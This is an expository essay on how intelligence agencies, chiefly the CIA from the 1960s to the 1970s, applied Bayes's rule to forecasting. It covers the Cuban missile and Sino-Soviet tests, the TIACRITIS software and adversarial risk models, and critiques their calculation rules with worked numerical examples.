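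An indicator is a present event that makes the outcome more or less probable. A report of an indicator can't be stronger evidence about the outcome than the indicator itself. Even a perfect witness's report of the failed test has a ratio of only 8, because some plants recover from a failed test and open on time.

Much of the method works the same way for forecasts. The test has already happened, so the analyst can judge the technician's hit rate and false-positive rate as a juror would judge Pelser's. Two reports of the same failure are as redundant in a forecast as in a trial. But no law lists what must happen before a plant opens, the generalisations must hold in the future as well as the past, and the people whose behaviour the analyst is forecasting may react or deceive.

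Asking about plans can make a forecast more like a question about the past, because a plan either already exists or doesn't, and a source could have heard people discussing it. Schweitzer, in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, describes CIA reports from the 1970s that used hypotheses such as "Israel plans to launch an attack" within 30 days. The analyst still has to work out the probability of an attack from the probability of a plan. If the evidence makes a plan 60% probable, governments carry out 70% of such plans, and the chance of an attack without a plan is 2%, then the probability of an attack is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 43%.

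### Evidence about a changing situation

Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's early research on Bayes's rule, found several problems that are especially troublesome in forecasting. Many of his examples in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* come from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

Evidence about a government's policy loses force with time. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even if they were sincere, they could have changed their minds by October. An analyst therefore has to estimate in advance how quickly a piece of evidence will lose force, or regularly recheck whether older evidence still matters.

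Evidence can also help to cause or prevent the outcome. President Kennedy publicly warned Moscow in 1962 against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. The warning might deter Moscow, which would lower the odds on missiles. An analyst applying Bayes's rule mechanically might overlook this and raise the odds, thinking Kennedy more likely to give a warning if missiles were coming. Zlotnick recommends supposing that the odds were even before the warning and judging directly what they would be afterwards. Under Bayes's rule, the new odds equal the likelihood ratio because the prior odds were 1 to 1.

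This shortcut leaves out how strongly the analyst expected the warning. Suppose the analyst thinks missiles are 10% probable if Kennedy gives a warning and 20% probable if he doesn't. If the analyst had thought a warning 50% likely, the prior probability of missiles was 15% and the warning has a ratio of 0.63. If the analyst had thought it 90% likely, the prior was 11% and the ratio is 0.90. An expected warning should change the forecast less, because the prior already includes most of its effect.

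Another problem arises when one hypothesis covers everything except a single dramatic outcome. Zlotnick imagines a big power moving troops towards a small neighbour. "No invasion" could mean that the big power is leaving its neighbour alone, or that it is applying strong pressure without intending to invade. Suppose troop movements have a probability of 0.9 before an invasion, 0.8 during a campaign of pressure, and 0.05 otherwise. If the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance of pressure without an invasion, the movements have a likelihood ratio of 7.2 in favour of invasion. After weeks of threats and military alerts, that chance might rise to 95%, and the ratio would fall to 1.2. The evidence just before an invasion may therefore do little to distinguish it from a bluff, although the difference will seem obvious afterwards.

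### The Cuban missile test

In 1967 the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence tried Bayes's rule on the evidence from before the Cuban missile crisis. Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, reports that the test started with the odds as of January 1962, which were 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union sending strategic missiles to Cuba. Each item of evidence then received a likelihood ratio and a reliability rating, the probability that the evidence was accurate.

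For example, signs of friction between Cuba and Moscow had a ratio of 1 to 1.2, since Moscow might be slightly less willing to trust a difficult ally with missiles. The signs had a reliability rating of 0.8. Reports that a Cuban hinted in September at important new military capabilities had a ratio of 1.5 to 1, but a reliability rating of only 0.5.

The odds were 3 to 1 against missiles by mid-September and 1 to 1 by the end of the first week of October. The September figure agreed with the agency's published estimate at the time, but the calculation also showed how quickly the odds were changing. Photographs confirmed the missiles later in October. The test is weak evidence that the method would have helped, because whoever chose the ratios in 1967 knew what had happened.

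To allow for the possibility that a report was a complete fabrication, Zlotnick raised the likelihood ratio to the power of the reliability rating. A ratio of 1.5 with a rating of 0.5 therefore became 1.5^0.5, or 1.22. This works well enough for weak evidence but badly for strong evidence. Suppose the odds are even, and a report with a 50% chance of being fabricated describes an event with a likelihood ratio of 800. The rule gives odds of 28 to 1. But if the report is fabricated, it is not evidence either way, and the probability is still 50%. If it is genuine, the probability is nearly 100%. The average is about 75%, or odds of only 3 to 1.

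The test also had to deal with more than 200 earlier reports of missiles in Cuba, made by agents and refugees and unconfirmed by aerial photography. An analyst who thought Moscow would never send missiles would doubt a refugee who claimed to have seen one, so the reliability rating would depend on the hypothesis being assessed. Zlotnick suggested leaving out the rating in such cases and asking how much more probable an unconfirmed report would be if missiles were coming than if they were not. This treats the report itself as the evidence, as Schum does with E*. To avoid double-counting, the test also combined several reports of one event into a single item.

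### The Sino-Soviet border dispute

In August 1969, several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Fisk, in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, describes how the CIA used the warning to test Bayes's rule on a crisis whose outcome nobody yet knew. Six senior analysts from six CIA offices took part:

1. On 30 August, each analyst gave a probability that the Soviet Union would attack during September.
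2. On 5 September, each listed the events of the past week that had influenced their opinion.
3. The organisers combined the lists, merging items that referred to the same event.
4. Each analyst judged how probable it was that each event on the list had really happened, since they disagreed about some of the raw intelligence.
5. Each analyst judged how probable each event would be if an attack was coming and if it wasn't.
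6. The organisers used a modified form of Bayes's rule to calculate a new probability of an attack for each analyst.
7. They repeated the procedure every week, starting from the previous week's calculated probability.

The analysts also gave a new direct estimate each week, so the organisers could compare it with the calculated one.

| Analyst | Starting probability of an attack | Calculated probabilities compared with later direct estimates |
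|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | Lower |
| B | 85% | Higher |
| C | 40% | Lower |
| D | 25% | Lower |
| E | 35% | Lower |
| F | 20% | Lower |

One possible event on the list was that the Soviet Union had not called up any reservists. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that Analyst D thought this had a probability of 0.4 if an attack was coming and 0.9 if it wasn't. If D was certain there had been no call-up, the probability of an attack would fall from 25% to 13%. If D was certain there had been one, it would rise to 67%. If D was only 90% sure there had been no call-up, a standard way to allow for the doubt is to take a weighted average of the two results, 0.9 × 13% + 0.1 × 67%, which gives 18%.

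The Soviet Union did not attack, so the calculated probabilities were better than the direct estimates for five of the six analysts. But all six analysts were forecasting the same event, so this was only one test. A method that lowered every probability regardless of the evidence would have done better than the direct estimates for all six.

The hypothesis was also not precise enough. Fisk variously describes it as an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capabilities, a major attack, a nuclear attack, and a war. These could have very different probabilities, and an analyst thinking of a conventional attack might reasonably give a higher figure than one thinking of a nuclear strike. Some of the initial disagreement between 20% and 85% may therefore have arisen because analysts interpreted the question differently.

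Fisk concluded that the test had not shown the method to be better at forecasting. He valued it more as "a kind of accounting system". Before the test, analysts accused one another of ignoring important facts, and nobody could check because there was no record of what each had considered. Afterwards, anyone could see from the numbers that Analyst B thought a visit to Beijing by the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was irrelevant, while Analyst E thought it was strong evidence against a war. The analysts couldn't tell from the numbers which of them was right, but they could see which disagreements to discuss. Analysts C and E also said that the meetings helped them exchange information and ideas with other offices.

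### Regular reports in the 1970s

From 1974 the CIA's Office of Political Research used the method in regular reports. Schweitzer describes three series, on the possibility of a North Vietnamese offensive, a war between the Soviet Union and China, and a war between Israel and its neighbours. Analysts submitted items of evidence on the first day, and a coordinator sent everyone the combined list. Each analyst then worked alone to judge how probable each item would be if each hypothesis were true. Preparing the charts and printing took about two more days, which made the procedure too slow for a crisis.

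For the Middle East, the analysts usually started with a probability of 70% to 95% that nobody was planning major hostilities within 30 days. One sample item of evidence was a statement by Israel's finance minister that the economy was one of "war and scarcity". In Schweitzer's simplified calculation, the statement has a probability of 99% if Israel is planning a major attack on Syria and 80% if it isn't, so it raises the probability of such a plan from 10% to 12%.

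That is a small change, but ten independent items of the same strength would raise the probability from 10% to 48%. If the items were statements from ten ministers repeating one government message, nearly all of that increase would be a mistake. The office asked analysts to rate only one item from any set they thought overlapped, but this depended on them noticing the overlap.

The office did not ask analysts to judge source reliability separately. They were supposed to allow for it when judging the probability of an item, by giving less reliable items more similar probabilities under the different hypotheses. This saved work but made the reasons for a disagreement harder to find. If one analyst gave an item a ratio of 4 and another gave it 1.2, a reader couldn't tell whether they disagreed about the source's reliability or about what the event meant.

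Missing evidence was another difficulty, because intelligence reports usually describe changes. When it seemed necessary, the coordinator added an item to ask how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that only the listed events would happen and come to light. An analyst could then count a quiet month as evidence against a war.

The question always concerned the next 30 days, so old evidence gradually became irrelevant. The office therefore recalculated from the starting probabilities each time, using only evidence from a fixed recent period. It also updated the starting probabilities at intervals, which could lead to double-counting if an analyst's new starting probability already took account of evidence still on the list.

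Some analysts adjusted their judgements to change results that were heading in a direction they disliked. This was rare, and the office almost eliminated it by removing names from the Bayesian charts and giving analysts a separate chart for publishing their personal opinions.

Schweitzer thought the reports were a useful addition to ordinary analysis, and that the calculations moved towards "no hostilities" earlier than the analysts' intuitions did. But all the successful predictions were that something would not happen. He acknowledged that it would be hard to judge the method's predictive value until one of the wars it covered broke out. If a war had a 2% chance of starting in any month, there would be a 67% chance that it wouldn't start within 20 months, so someone who always predicted peace would probably have a perfect record too.

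*Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs* (Heuer, 1978) describes how the CIA received this work. Heuer, who devised Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, then headed the agency's Methods and Forecasting Division. He writes that analysts' first reactions to the new methods ranged from scepticism to hostility, but they typically found the projects worthwhile afterwards. He still expected such methods to remain a very small part of the agency's political research, because most questions it had to answer, such as what would happen in Yugoslavia after Tito's death, required a written essay.

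The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency tried something simpler in 1976. According to Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* (2014), it added percentages to some of its judgements and a letter from A to C for confidence in the source material. It surveyed 750 readers, and most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages but had little enthusiasm for the letters. The agency kept only the percentages. This left readers without a separate rating of the sources, which is the kind of ancillary evidence they would need to question a probability. Marchio writes in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026), a history of this period, that many of the decade's innovations disappeared and that agencies had to rediscover them after the September 11 attacks and the 2003 Iraq War.

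### A worked example from 1977

Forecasters have an advantage over people who study unsolved crimes because they usually find out what happened. Barclay, Brown and Kelly (1977), in *Handbook for Decision Analysis*, describe weekly forecasts by an intelligence agency in Washington of events such as coups and arms shipments. They sorted the forecasts by probability into groups of about 100, and most groups were well calibrated. Analysts can therefore give good probabilities for singular political events, though the test covered only their final probabilities, not their likelihoods.

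The handbook also shows how to build a forecast from evidence several steps away. An analyst wants to know whether Country A intends to develop nuclear weapons within five years, and starts with a probability of 50%. There are seven items of evidence. Some bear directly on the hypothesis, while others bear on an activity, such as research on high explosives, or on an indicator of that activity. The analyst judges the probabilities for each link, and the calculation works upwards from the evidence as it did for the technician's report. The handbook gives the likelihoods for each line of argument, from which one can calculate these ratios:

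| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Country A threatens a neighbour with "drastic" weapons | 2.0 |
| Directors of research meet for a week | 1.2 |
| Scientists publish less about high explosives | 1.2 |
| New cooling towers, more use of heavy water, cancelled plutonium sales, and no change in nuclear testing | 1.03 |

Together they have a ratio of 3.1, which raises the probability from 50% to 76%. If the prior probability were 10%, the same evidence would raise it to only 26%.

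The four items in the last row have almost no effect, though they sound alarming, because the analyst thinks Country A would have a 90% chance of running a nuclear research programme if it intended to build weapons and an 80% chance if it didn't. Even proof of the programme would have a ratio of only 1.1. High-explosive research distinguishes the hypotheses much better, with probabilities of 95% and 35%, but a fall in publications is weak evidence of it. Proof of that research would raise the final probability to 87%. The analyst should therefore look for better evidence about explosives rather than more signs of a nuclear research programme, such as cooling towers.

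Barclay and colleagues use the example to show how easily an analyst can count evidence twice. Suppose an eighth item is as strong a sign of increased scientific activity as the fall in publications. An analyst who copies the whole line of argument and multiplies by its ratio again gets a total of 3.8. That is too high, because the total would be only 3.6 even if the analyst knew for certain that scientific activity had increased. The analyst should combine the two signs at the point where both bear on scientific activity, before working upwards, which gives 3.4.

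The handbook's longer case is also about the present: whether Country B has a research programme on detecting submarines from their effects on the sea's surface. Nine items of evidence raise the probability of a programme focused on understanding the physics from 10% to 69%. To predict when Country B will have a working detector, an analyst would still need to judge how often such research succeeds and how long it takes.

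### Software for building arguments

Schum later worked with computer scientists at George Mason University on software that helps intelligence analysts construct arguments. Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues (2011) describe a program called TIACRITIS in *Computational Theory and Cognitive Assistant for Intelligence Analysis*. In their example, an analyst named Mavis reads that a canister of radioactive caesium is missing from a warehouse in Maryland. She wonders whether someone will set off a dirty bomb (one that spreads radioactive material) in Washington.

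Mavis and the program first construct a chain from the newspaper report to the bomb. The canister may be missing, someone may have stolen it, the thief may be linked to terrorists, the terrorists may build a bomb, and they may set it off in Washington. They also list alternatives at each step, such as that someone misplaced the canister or that the thief works for a competitor.

Then they turn each hypothesis into questions that evidence could answer. If the canister is missing, it must have been in the warehouse, no longer be there, and not have been checked out. The warehouse supervisor confirms all three and mentions that the lock looks forced. A security video shows someone loading a container into a truck, so Mavis checks the guard's record of vehicles. The program also divides the believability of the supervisor's testimony into Schum's attributes of competence and credibility. It learns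 from the arguments analysts build, so it can suggest similar steps in later cases.

If the theft happened, it is in the past, so Mavis can look for witnesses and records. The last two steps are forecasts, and checking the supervisor's credibility more carefully won't help her estimate how often terrorists who obtain caesium manage to build a bomb.

TIACRITIS expresses probabilities in words. "Likely", for example, means 55% to 75%. For each item of evidence, the analyst judges how probable the hypothesis would be if the item were true, and how believable the item is. The program takes the lower of the two as the item's force. If several items favour a hypothesis, it uses the strongest. Analysts can choose among several rules for combining smaller hypotheses into a larger one, including taking the lowest probability when all of them must be true.

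These simple rules can give very different answers from the laws of probability. Mavis's theory of the theft requires four events: a truck entered the site, someone took the canister from its locker, someone loaded it into the truck, and the truck left with it. If each has a 65% probability, the whole story is "likely" under the lowest-value rule. If the four events were independent, its probability would be only 18%. They are not independent, since a loaded truck would probably leave, but the rule gives the same answer whether or not they are.

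Using only the strongest item can lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose two independent reports would each raise the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 65%. Together they should raise it to 78%, but the program would still rate the hypothesis "likely". The rule prevents double-counting when one report repeats another, but it also discards genuine corroboration. The program also doesn't require a false-positive rate for each source, so it can't calculate a report's likelihood ratio.

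Tecuci, Schum and colleagues (2013) argue in *Recognizing and Countering Biases in Intelligence Analysis with TIACRITIS* that TIACRITIS helps analysts recognise and partly counter their biases. It may well help when analysts have forgotten an alternative hypothesis or neglected a source's credibility. But the program's own rule will make analysts overconfident if they accept the word "likely" for a long story.

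### Opponents who react

A generalisation about an opponent may stop being true if the opponent learns of it, a problem that doesn't arise with generalisations about equipment repairs. If the Soviet leadership knew that American analysts watched for a call-up of reserves, it could have prepared a surprise attack without one. The earlier calculation assumed a probability of 0.4 that there would be no call-up if an attack was coming. If this is raised to 0.8 to allow for secrecy, the absence of a call-up lowers the probability of an attack from 25% to 23%, instead of to 13%.

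In *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues propose forecasting an opponent's action by modelling the opponent's decision. Suppose a company wants to know whether a criminal will attack its computers. The criminal will attack if success seems likely enough to make the attempt worthwhile. The company doesn't know how high a chance of success the criminal requires or how high the criminal thinks the chance is, so it assigns a probability distribution to each. The probability of an attack is then the probability that the perceived chance exceeds the required one.

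In one of their examples, the chance of success that criminals require before attacking is probably low, averaging one third. Without extra security, the criminals see their chance as between 50% and 100%, which makes an attack 92% probable. With extra security, they see it as between 10% and 40%, and the probability of an attack falls to 43%. The model's forecast depends on what the company does, unlike a forecast from a fixed generalisation such as "criminals usually attack companies like this one".

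Ríos Insua and colleagues also claim that this approach gives more precise estimates than asking for the probability of an attack directly. They compare the variance of simulated estimates from their model with the variance of direct judgements that could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. But the variance they report for their model is only the random error of the simulation. For a probability of 2/3 and 10,000 random draws, that variance is about 0.000022, which matches their figure. More draws would reduce it further without adding to what the company knows about the criminal. The better argument for the model is that people may know something about an attacker's costs and motives even if they have no idea how probable an attack is.

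### Questions without experts

Breaking a forecast into smaller judgements helps only if someone can make them. In a 2014 paper, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy*, Granger Morgan warned that on some topics nobody has the knowledge needed for informed predictions. Experts interviewed on such a topic can still give coherent numbers.

An engineer who has seen many repairs has some basis for judging how long the next one will take. In 1969, a specialist on the Soviet Union might have known a great deal about its leaders and army, but had never seen them decide whether to attack a neighbour with nuclear weapons. Ancillary evidence could help that specialist decide whether to believe a report of troop movements. It would help less in judging how often such movements lead to war, because that depends on a generalisation based on hardly any cases.

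When the prior odds have little basis, Zlotnick suggests reporting only how much the evidence has changed them. In the Cuban test, the evidence had raised the odds of missiles tenfold by early October, whatever odds an analyst had started with. Policymakers might have found that useful even if they distrusted the initial 10 to 1. But the factor of ten is calculated from judged likelihoods, so the approach doesn't help when nobody knows how a government would behave if it were about to act.
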